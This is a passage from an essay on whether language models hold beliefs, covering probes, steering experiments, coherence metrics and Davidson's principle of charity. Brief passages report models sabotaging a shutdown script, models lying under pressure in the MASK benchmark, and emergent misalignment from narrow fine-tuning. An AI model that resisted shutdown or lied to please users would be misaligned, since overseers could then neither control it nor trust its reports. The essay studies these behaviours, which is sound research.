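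This limits what the courier firm could learn from a probe. The assistant can get the closure directly from the notice, but it has to combine the notice with the map and the address to work out that a particular route is blocked. A probe trained on simple facts might give a reliable reading for "The bridge is closed" but a useless one for "This route is blocked".

Uniformity is not enough to identify a belief either, because a state that tracked what most people would say could work the same way across all topics.

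### Use

The use requirement is that the model draws on the state when it produces text, as one draws on a belief. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that probing only finds correlations, so a probe alone cannot establish that the model uses the state this way.

Researchers therefore alter the activations and observe how the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, while shifting its activations from the supposed "true" side to the "false" side or the reverse. If such changes systematically make a model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using the state to track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a more practical test, in which someone who wants to stay dry in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model normally recommends the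 umbrella, but recommends the newspaper after researchers push its state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the state probably functions as a belief.

In most cases it's harder to say what the model ought to do differently. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would use them to say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that there is no general test for whether a model uses a representation while researchers don't fully understand how the model produces its output. Also, many states that guide a model are not beliefs. For example, an instruction to answer in French affects every word of the reply but doesn't represent anything as true.

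### Two studies from 2026

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the channel that every layer reads from and adds to, and on single attention heads, which carry information between tokens. In large models the probes separated true from false statements well, as accuracy requires. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on varied data produced truth directions that held across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it by calibrating the probes, which makes the readings comparable to probabilities, and by testing them on datasets not used to train them.

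The results were most encouraging for the attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had also found that probes on heads consistently did better than probes on whole layers. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the right role.

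Their study is the most direct test of the criteria so far, but a belief should meet all four, and the state that does best on one may not do best on another. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, truth directions specific to one type of truth steered models more effectively than general ones. The direction that best meets the uniformity criterion may therefore not be the one that most strongly guides the model.

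Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, did not look for a truth direction. They set up a contest between two answers and measured how strongly each was present while the model reasoned. In one task they told a model that the capital of France is New York, sometimes citing an encyclopedia and sometimes an anonymous Reddit post, and then asked for the capital. As the model wrote out its reasoning, they copied its activations, one at a time, into a separate run of the same model. That run had the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied activation took the place of the one for "x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted the activation as encoding Paris. They call the share of activations that encode an answer its belief dominance:

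BD(*g*, *b*) = (1 / (|*g*| · *L*)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(*h*ᵢₗ, *b*)

In this formula, *g* is the reasoning, |*g*| its length in tokens, *L* the number of layers, and *b* the answer. The term ψ is 1 if the activation *h*ᵢₗ, at token *i* and layer *l*, encodes *b*, and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting New York's dominance from Paris's gives a score between −1 and 1, which is positive when Paris is more dominant.

The median score was 0.45 for the model Gemma-3-27B and 0.61 for Llama-3.3-70B when the prompt contained no false claim. When the prompt flatly asserted that the capital was New York, the score fell to −0.35 for Gemma and 0.21 for Llama. Citing the encyclopedia shifted scores further toward the false answer than citing Reddit did, by 0.18 for Gemma and 0.07 for Llama. Mentioning only that New York is a city had a much smaller effect than asserting that it was the capital, so the measure reflects more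 than the presence of a name.

To test whether these states affect the answer, the researchers repeatedly added an activation encoding the losing answer while the model reasoned. They did the same in a second task, where the model had to work out what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen". Across both tasks and both models, the balance between the answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Only some of these shifts were large enough to change the answer. Unrelated activations had no similar effect.

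This is good evidence that the states guide what the models say, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that arises in response to an input and guides the reply, whether or not the model takes it to be true. Gemma's score was lowest of all, at −0.49, when they told it to treat the user's word as authoritative. A person who answered "New York" under that instruction might only be playing along. (They also tested whether models can monitor and report such states, which is a separate question.)

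### A record of a system's thoughts

Researchers can find that the concept "New York" is active inside a model without finding a complete thought about New York. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete thought can play different roles, since a system that represents a war as having broken out may believe that it has, want it to, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

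Chalmers therefore argues for what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system through its attitudes to whole propositions. His long-term goal is a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's beliefs, credences, goals and other attitudes as they change. For the assistant, the log might show a credence of 0.95 that the bridge is closed, then the goal of delivering the parcel, then the choice of route. If the bridge entry had disappeared before planning began, the firm would know where to look for the fault. An ideal log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude.

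He expects this to take decades. So far, probes can only check propositions that researchers have thought of in advance, though Feng and colleagues have begun to assemble simple ones, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from separate probes for names and countries. Other methods have similar limits. Meng and colleagues located activations that seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location and edited the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed only some of what a belief would affect.

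### Evidence from inside and evidence from behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods like these are too fragile to settle what a model believes. One reason is that the results depend on the categories researchers choose. Probes on the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

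Friedman and Duede worry mainly that probes can't rule out explanations other than belief, such as acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An assistant might believe that a bridge is closed and still accept, for route planning, that every road on the map is open. Both states could guide what it does, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent. Friedman and Duede say the two differ because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell which state the assistant has, one would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what it does. Friedman and Duede think it would be just as hard to detect with a probe beliefs that are divided into fragments, each guiding behaviour only in some situations.

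Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour instead, by varying a model's instructions, its tools, the wording of requests and the earlier conversation. In an example they take from neuroscience, researchers had studied how electric fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. The researchers realised that prey produce much narrower signals only when they watched the fish hunt, and testing those signals led them to discover a filtering mechanism.

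Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside models partly because they thought models showed too little behaviour to infer beliefs from. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They also wrote in 2024 that models don't make long-term plans. Today's agents do, so the lack of behaviour is now a weaker reason to look inside models, but full access to their activations is still a good one.

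*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) shows that the two kinds of evidence work best together. The researchers got Llama-3.3-70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, for example that light travels through an invisible "aether". The model seems to have learned to talk like these figures without coming to share their views. Training it on 300 answers in character raised the probe's readings for such claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When the researchers had the model assert one of these claims and then asked "Are you sure?", it stood by the claim just 14% of the time.

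More thorough character training raised the probe readings by 0.12, and the model then stood by the claims 62% of the time. The researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For the false statements whose readings moved most, such as denials of historical atrocities, the readings rose by 0.28, but the misaligned models defended their falsehoods only 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because the statements were different, but the ranking of the two kinds of training depends on whether they are judged by probe readings or by conversations.

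### When a probe finds a contradiction

Suppose that while the assistant plans its route, a probe gives 0.9 for "The bridge is closed" and 0.9 for "The bridge is open". The assistant might believe both. But Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as one mark of a belief, so they would also take these readings as a sign that the probe had found something other than belief. They note that for Davidson and David Lewis, another philosopher who worked on interpretation, a system must be largely coherent to have any beliefs at all.

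Researchers could try to tell these possibilities apart by testing the probe on other roads. If it gave sensible pairs of readings for hundreds of them and failed only on the bridge, the conflict would probably be the assistant's own. If it gave high readings to both statements about most roads, it would more likely be detecting something like whether the model had come across the road before. The early probes that had trouble with negation failed in this general way, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had not found beliefs, rather than that the models believed many contradictions. Bao and colleagues attributed the inconsistency to the models. Even if they are right, a weak model with no consistent truth direction may lack the kind of belief-like state they were looking for.

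Rejecting every probe that detected a contradiction would be circular, because researchers could then never discover that a model had contradictory beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by treating coherence as a matter of degree, and they point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either. On their view, a model can have beliefs despite a few conflicts, but not if conflict is pervasive, though they don't say how much conflict is too much.

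Their criterion also applies only to what a model believes at one time. They leave open whether its beliefs must be stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a single conversation. The assistant answered the dispatcher before it planned the route. If a probe found "closed" during the answer and "open" during the planning, each reading could belong to a coherent set of beliefs, and the current criterion would not count against either.

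## How a model's states conflict and how the conflict is measured

In the bridge case, an answer conflicts with an action. A model's answers can also conflict with each other, its internal states can conflict with its output, and its state after receiving information can fail to fit its earlier state. Contradictory beliefs could explain each of these conflicts, but there are usually several more ordinary explanations to rule out first.

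### Answer against answer

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, give the example of XLM-Roberta, an early language model that judged Warsaw to be north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. These judgments can't all be true, and it's hard to read the questions in a way that would make the answers consistent.

Many other contradictions are easier to excuse. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that even a perfectly coherent model may answer the same question differently if the question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent between the answers. In one earlier experiment, models often sabotaged a script for shutting them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority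 over finishing the task. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

Random sampling can also produce conflicting answers. If the assistant answers "closed" with probability 0.7 and "open" with probability 0.3, two separate runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Both runs come from the same state, which looks more like uncertainty than contradiction.

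To exclude ambiguity and make indifference unlikely, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the replies into positions, separating any two replies that nobody could sincerely stand behind together. They scored the spread of positions by its entropy:

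H = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the share of replies that take position *k*. If all 20 replies agree, H is 0. Raising *e* to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is 2 for a model that says "closed" ten times and "open" ten times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 effective positions. They took the same position in all 20 replies on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

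Models fine-tuned on one narrow type of example did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Another had learned innocuous facts that together match Hitler's biography. It often answered "Who are you?" as Hitler, but was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?", so it seems to have learned a tendency to mention Hitler rather than a false belief about its own identity.

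Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. They also ran a smaller test of how models handle rewording, using 20 factual questions that were each worded three ways, for example neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threatened punishment. The leading models again did very well and the narrowly trained ones poorly.

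Chance is a weaker excuse for conflicting answers within a single conversation, because the model can read its earlier answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies this with a game of twenty questions, in which the model is supposed to pick an object secretly and answer yes or no as the user tries to guess it. Two answers conflict if no object could fit both. But the text doesn't record a choice, so the model may never have made one. In that case, contradictory answers would not reflect any belief about the object.

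### The Minimal Assent Connection

Counting contradictory answers doesn't reveal how strongly a model holds either side. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose a way to get a credence from next-token probabilities, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The idea is to ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and see how likely it is to agree. Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", to get as(*p*). The replies that dissent, such as "no" and "never", give ds(*p*) in the same way. The model's credence in *p* is then:

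cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

The division removes replies that neither affirm nor deny the claim, such as "As an AI, I can't comment on that". Without it, a model that often dodged a question would appear to doubt the claim. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out replies like "I am quite sure that it is", so that they can ask separately whether a model's expressed confidence matches its credence. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice.

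Suppose the courier firm tries this on its assistant. For "The bridge is closed", the probability of assent is 0.56 and the probability of dissent is 0.24. For "The bridge is not closed", they are 0.48 and 0.32. In each case, the remaining 0.20 is the probability of a reply that does neither.

cr(closed) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70

cr(not closed) = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60

The two credences add up to 1.30, whereas a coherent believer's would add up to 1. The measure can detect this kind of conflict because its definition allows assent to "not closed" (here 0.48) to differ from dissent from "closed" (here 0.24).

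However, the assistant might lean towards "yes" whatever the question, or handle "not" badly, rather than have two strong and opposed beliefs. As with a probe, the firm could check for these faults by asking the same pair of questions about other roads. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found similar faults in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, where models' probability judgments often broke the rules of probability theory in systematic ways that resembled people's errors.

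Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures only revealed belief, meaning belief as it shows in a model's answers. The formula fails for a system that lies. If the assistant believed that the bridge was closed but had learned to reassure dispatchers by saying it was open, the formula would assign it a high credence that the bridge was open. If the assistant were playing a character, the formula would give the character's credence. The formula also uses only answers, so the route over the bridge would not affect the result.

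### Contradictions from consistent authors

Hofweber and colleagues think incoherent training text can leave a pre-trained model with a credence above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation. Betz and Richardson, who compare training to a vote, add that a model may become inconsistent even if every author it learned from is consistent.

Suppose three people write about the bridge. Ana thinks it is closed and that vans must therefore go round. Ben agrees that it is closed but thinks vans may still cross. Cara thinks it is open but accepts that vans would have to go round if it were closed.

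| | The bridge is closed | If it is closed, vans must go round | Vans must go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | True | True | True |
| Ben | True | False | False |
| Cara | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each writer in a group can be consistent even though a majority accepts each of two claims and a majority rejects a third that follows from them. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A model might have the same inconsistency if it learned each sentence separately and became more confident in a sentence the more writers asserted it.

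To see whether this happens, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 small societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items, which one can think of as tennis players ordered by height. The authors wrote short texts in an artificial language in which they could say only that one player was taller or shorter than another. Betz and Richardson trained a separate model on each society's texts. They then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and took the model's probability for the missing word as its degree of belief.

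Where most authors had a view and could express it, the models' degrees of belief came close to the share of authors on each side. The match was much looser for comparisons that few authors wrote about. Betz and Richardson then examined sets of three claims that can't all be true, such as that player 1 is taller than player 2, player 2 is taller than player 3, and player 3 is taller than player 1. They counted a violation when the two lowest degrees of belief in a set added up to more than 1. Degrees of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 would exceed the limit by 0.2, since the lowest two add up to 1.2. Some models had violations in as many as one in five sets.

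Models tended to be more inconsistent when the votes of the authors who wrote their training texts were too, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the voting effect caused the inconsistencies, since they see no other explanation. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so other factors probably contributed. Betz and Richardson leave open how far the effect explains contradictions in large models trained on ordinary language, which is far richer than their invented language.

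The effect also needs at least three linked claims. If 70% of authors say that the bridge is closed and the rest say that it isn't, copying those shares would give credences of 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to 1, rather than 0.70 and 0.60. The answer and the route fit the effect better, because they conflict only given a third claim, that vans can't cross a closed bridge. But the assistant learned of the closure from that morning's notice, so the vote among authors could at most have shaped its general assumptions about closed roads.

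### Answer against action

To compare what a model says with what it does fairly, the question and the task must depend on the same thing. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* pairs questions about a model's opinions and values with matching questions about what it would do. Bets also work, because a stated probability implies which side of a bet to take.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first asked how likely an event was, then separately gave the model the market's probability and told it to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 45%. In every condition, each model bet on the side its stated belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models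 often bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin toss, so the stronger models didn't simply misunderstand betting. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because a model usually bet on the same side when Pal and colleagues gave it a different goal for its winnings. A model might reasonably have moved its estimate part of the way towards the market's figure after seeing it, but that should shrink its bet, not switch its side. A more worrying possibility is that the prompt's wording influenced the bets, since the example prompt that Pal and colleagues print illustrates the task only with a bet on "Yes", which may have led to more bets on that side.

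Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect everything the model used to judge whether the patient was ill. The decision should then give an observer who knows the probability no further clue to the true diagnosis. If it does give one, the model had information about the diagnosis that its stated probability left out. This test doesn't require the researchers to say which action is correct.

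A model that acted at random would also pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added another, which requires the model's choices to shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. The only assumption either test makes about the model's preferences is that they stay fixed. Across four medical settings, the models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

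Smolin and Wilder found a similar result in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where the inferred number predicted most of the capable models' answers. They also gave nine models the same decision in different words. One version told the model to act if the probability was above 33%. Another said that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would gain two points or lose one. Someone who cared only about the average result would treat the three alike. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was worded as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this difference. Smolin and Wilder note that the weaker models' reluctance to bet might be caution about risk rather than incoherence.

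Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each model's state on a case with two numbers instead of one. If different beliefs had guided the models' answers and their decisions, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made no detectable difference. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted other responses over 90% as well as the whole set of answers did. These results are more encouraging than those of Pal and colleagues, partly because the models are newer and partly because Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy sign of a belief rather than as the belief itself. But each of their tasks was a single decision with the relevant facts in the prompt. An assistant that plans a route has to recall the closure without being prompted, which gives it more chances to go wrong.

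A model's account of its own reasons may also fail to match what it does. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model then named the attribute that had mattered most. From 400 such problems in each of three subject areas, they estimated how much weight each attribute carried in a model's choices:

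logit(*p*) = β₀ + Σ β*f* · *d**f*

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d**f* is A's advantage over B on attribute *f*, and β*f* is the weight of that attribute. The logit maps a probability between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is called its inferred driver.

On 100 new problems per area, the formula matched 80.4% of the models' choices, but models named the attribute that the formula identified as driving their choice only 61% of the time. Their answers weren't arbitrary, since they almost never named the symmetry of the packaging when Freedman and Toni substituted it for durability. Freedman and Toni say the models have "superficial belief", meaning stable priorities that guide their choices but that the models can only partly report. The 61% figure may understate how well models report these priorities, because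 the formula got about a fifth of the choices wrong and may sometimes have identified the wrong driver. Where two attributes contributed almost equally, naming the lesser one would hardly count as a mistake.

A model's words and actions can clearly conflict without the model having contradictory beliefs. If a model did something that it called harmful when asked separately, it might have acted against its own judgment, as people sometimes do.

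### Internal state against output

A model may also hold information internally that doesn't reach its answer or its action. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three openly available models on games with hidden information, including a simplified form of poker. They used probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' activations, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five comparisons. The exception was about a secret word, and there they had to use a different method to read the activations.

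The models also made poor use of this information. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that acting optimally on the probes' readings would have improved the results in about 95% of games. One partial explanation is that the models tended to favour a particular action letter, "A" or "B", whatever the state of the game. Another possibility is that the models never used the information, in which case it wasn't a belief in the sense that matters here. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" for the most accurate estimate a linear probe can extract, and they say this need not be what philosophers mean by the word.

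A model whose answer doesn't match its internal state may also be lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for lies without examining activations. They give a model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write publicity for a client whom the truth would embarrass. They also ask it about the same fact three times in neutral settings, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief and count a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. Among ten models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

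The rest of the design helps exclude other explanations. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that offer new evidence, which might change what the model believes. They also leave out matters of opinion, as well as obvious fiction, which would invite role-play. A similar check for the firm's assistant would compare its answers to several neutral questions about the bridge with its answer to a dispatcher who badly wants to hear that the bridge is open.

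When a model's answers to neutral questions conflict, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief. This is sensible in a study of lying because it avoids accusing a confused model of dishonesty. But it rules out contradictory beliefs by assumption, as does rejecting every probe that detects a contradiction. The method also assumes that the neutral answers are sincere, so a model that gave the same false answer to every neutral question would appear to believe it.

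### Before and after new information

A change of mind is a conflict when it doesn't fit what the model itself takes the evidence to show. If the assistant thought the bridge was open and then received a notice of its closure, it ought to change its view, so the change alone isn't a conflict.

Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 0.2 that the bridge is closed. It thinks that such a notice would arrive with a probability of 0.9 if the bridge were closed, and 0.05 if it were open, perhaps because someone forgot to withdraw an old one. Its new credence should then be:

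P(closed | notice) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82

If it reports 0.4 instead, its answers don't fit together, whether or not the bridge is really closed.

Pal and colleagues ran this test on 767 patient records. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements and derived its credence that the patient had diabetes from the probabilities it gave to the answers "T" and "F", much as in the yes-or-no version of the Minimal Assent Connection. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked the model how likely those measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used its replies to calculate what the new credence should have been. The root-mean-square gap between the model's new credence and the calculated one, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 0.24 for the most consistent model, a small version of Llama 3.1, and about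 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the extra measurements made its predictions worse.

These results don't show which answer is wrong. A model may update sensibly but be bad at judging how likely a given set of measurements is among people with diabetes, a question most doctors would also find strange. The models also had to answer with a single letter, with no room to reason.

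*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pre-trained models updated their credences more consistently, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. All of the models still updated too little. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) separated consistency from problem-solving ability by using multiple-choice questions in which any choice could be correct. It tested whether a model's belief stayed consistent as its context grew. Size alone didn't improve this consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. That training also increased the number of logical errors, so a model can keep to its position more reliably while reasoning worse about it.

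A later state can also conflict with an earlier one because the model no longer has the same information, for example when the notice is missing from the context in which the assistant plans its route. Giving the assistant the notice again and asking for another route would test this explanation. If the new route still crossed the bridge, missing information couldn't be the whole cause.

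## Whether contradiction rules out belief

If a system's states conflict badly, one possible conclusion is that they are not beliefs. For the courier firm's assistant, the argument would be:

1. A state is a belief only if it belongs to a large set of attitudes that mostly fit together and make sense of what the system does.
2. The assistant's states do not form such a set.
3. Therefore, the assistant has no beliefs.

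The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the assistant has beliefs must reject at least one premise. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first, but for language models the second matters at least as much, and a single bad route does little to support it.

### Why beliefs might have to fit together

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, discusses a computer that reports that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. We can learn this from the computer, but Davidson denies that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He argues that it would need a great many other beliefs to have even one. This is holism about belief, the view that what a belief is about depends on its connections with other beliefs. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*,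 gives the example that someone who thinks there is a gun in a desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid and that drawers have space inside.

A current language model can explain what a flight is and where Turin is, so it comes much closer to meeting this condition than the computers Davidson had in mind. He had other doubts about computers, such as whether one that had never encountered a dog could mean anything by "dog", but he saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think.

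The first premise requires many connected states, and the connections must be mostly rational. Davidson's example is a woman who believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she then says something that seems to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. He thinks this reflects what beliefs are, and not just how rarely people contradict themselves, because "what is too far out of line is not thought". We identify a belief partly by what follows from it, so a state with none of the right consequences would be some other belief, or no belief.

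An interpreter therefore has to assume that a speaker is largely rational and largely right about the world. This assumption is called the principle of charity, and Davidson thinks nobody could identify a speaker's beliefs without it. Ludwig separates the demand for rationality from the demand for truth. Only the first matters here, because an assistant that consistently treated the bridge as open would be wrong without contradicting itself.

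David Lewis reached a similar view by asking what would settle a person's beliefs if we already knew every physical fact about them. He answered that the person has the beliefs and desires that best satisfy several principles together. One principle favours the beliefs the person ought to have, given their evidence. Another favours beliefs and desires that make sense of what the person does. In the assistant's case, the first principle favours "closed" because of the notice, and the second favours "open" because of the route. One such clash need not defeat an interpretation that works well elsewhere, because Lewis was looking for the best overall fit. But if the principles clashed on every subject, no set of beliefs and desires would fit well, and there would be little reason to say that the assistant believed anything.

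### How much coherence a believer needs

No person is perfectly consistent, so the first premise is plausible only if it allows for some inconsistency. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that a believer must draw some, but not all, of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some, but not all, of the inconsistencies among them. Part of his reason was that no creature with limited time and memory could do more.

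On this account, the assistant's failure to send the van another way doesn't settle whether it has the belief. We would also want to know whether it draws other obvious conclusions from the closure, such as that deliveries to the far bank will be late, and whether it ever corrects itself, as it might if the dispatcher objected, "But you just told me it was closed!" An assistant that never did any of this would fail Cherniak's test, however reliably it answered "closed".

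Cherniak didn't think a believer had to make any particular inference. He imagined creatures who find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard, and the philosopher Stephen Stich used the same idea against the view that all thinkers must share a stock of rational beliefs. Ludwig doubts that the story makes sense. The creatures are supposed to use our concepts to make difficult inferences, but we wouldn't credit anyone with those concepts if they couldn't follow the simplest inferences involving them. This is a more serious problem for attributing beliefs to the assistant than Cherniak's test is. A system that never inferred from a bridge being closed that vans couldn't cross it would seem to lack the concept of a closed bridge. But a system could miss that inference once and still have the concept.

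Stich also argued from ordinary human mistakes. In one of his examples, a boy sells a glass of lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. Nobody concludes that the boy has no beliefs about money. We naturally say that he made a mistake in arithmetic, and we could not say that if having beliefs required perfect rationality.

Psychologists have produced mistakes like this on a large scale. In the selection task, which Ludwig describes, students see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Behind each letter is a number, and behind each number is a letter. The students have to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that any vowel has an odd number behind it. The right choice is E and 4, since an even number with a vowel behind it would break the rule. Many students turn over the 5 instead of the 4.

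Ludwig replies that experimenters can recognise this as a mistake only because they already take the students to be largely rational. The students have understood the instructions, want to do the task and believe that the cards have two sides. Some may also have read the rule as implying its converse, as people often do in conversation, which would explain why they turn over the 5. He concludes that the experiments do not refute the first premise. But if he is right, the premise sets such a low standard that students can fail a simple logic problem and still meet it, and an assistant that sends a van over a closed bridge might meet it too.

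Delusions are a harder test because they involve more serious failures of rationality. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Yet some never search for the missing person or call the police, and they go on living with the supposed impostor. Some philosophers have concluded that such delusions are not beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti replies in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that ordinary beliefs have the same faults to a lesser degree. People keep superstitions and prejudices against the evidence, and don't consistently act on them. Excluding delusions for these faults would also exclude much of what everyone counts as belief.

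Bortolotti's argument gives some support to the claim that the assistant, despite its route, believes the bridge is closed, but less to the claim that the assistant has beliefs at all. Someone with the Capgras delusion still knows where they live, what day it is and how to make tea, so nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Whether the assistant has any is part of what we are trying to find out.

Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, challenges the first premise more directly. Gibson describes possible modules, or specialised parts of a mind, that are so irrational that they put the principle of charity in doubt. If such a module could count as an agent, agents would not have to obey rational norms. Davidson's defenders could reply that only the whole person is an agent, and that the person is rational enough. The same disagreement could arise over a route-planning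 component that ignored closures but belonged to an otherwise rational assistant.

### Conflict in one place and conflict everywhere

Davidson accepted that people can be irrational, and even that someone can believe both a claim and its negation, so long as they don't combine the two into a single belief. He thought we easily understand small lapses when the person's other beliefs make sense. He once walked into his neighbours' house at Princeton, thinking it was his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being exceptionally kind. When he noticed that the furniture was different, he supposed that his wife had rearranged it. We can say precisely what he got wrong because he was right about so much else, including who his neighbours were, what a drink was and that his wife sometimes moved the furniture.

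Larger failures remove this background. Davidson observes that the more extreme the irrationality we attribute to someone, the less clear it is how to describe any of their attitudes, including those that seem normal. He doesn't list the principles a thinker must obey or say how many violations would be too many.

How many of the assistant's beliefs the conflict could rule out therefore depends on how far it spreads. Suppose the assistant plans sensible routes round every other closure in the city and fails only at this bridge. Then the conflict could at most rule out its belief that this bridge is closed. It would still believe that other roads were closed, that the parcel was going to the far bank and that vans travel by road. We would need to attribute some of these beliefs to it even to describe the route as a mistake.

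If the system reported every closure correctly but ignored every closure when planning, we would have reason to deny that it had any beliefs about closures, or even the concept of a closure. But it might still plan around distances, addresses and delivery times in a way that made sense only if it had beliefs about them.

Finally, suppose the conflict extends to everything the assistant deals with. It says the depot is north of the river but plans every route as if it were south. It calls a parcel fragile and packs it under a crate, and it gives a different address each time someone rewords the question. No set of beliefs and desires would explain more than a small part of this behaviour. The argument is strong here, because anyone who accepts the first premise should also accept that this assistant has no beliefs. To reach the same conclusion from the bridge case alone, we would have to assume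 the assistant was this inconsistent about everything.

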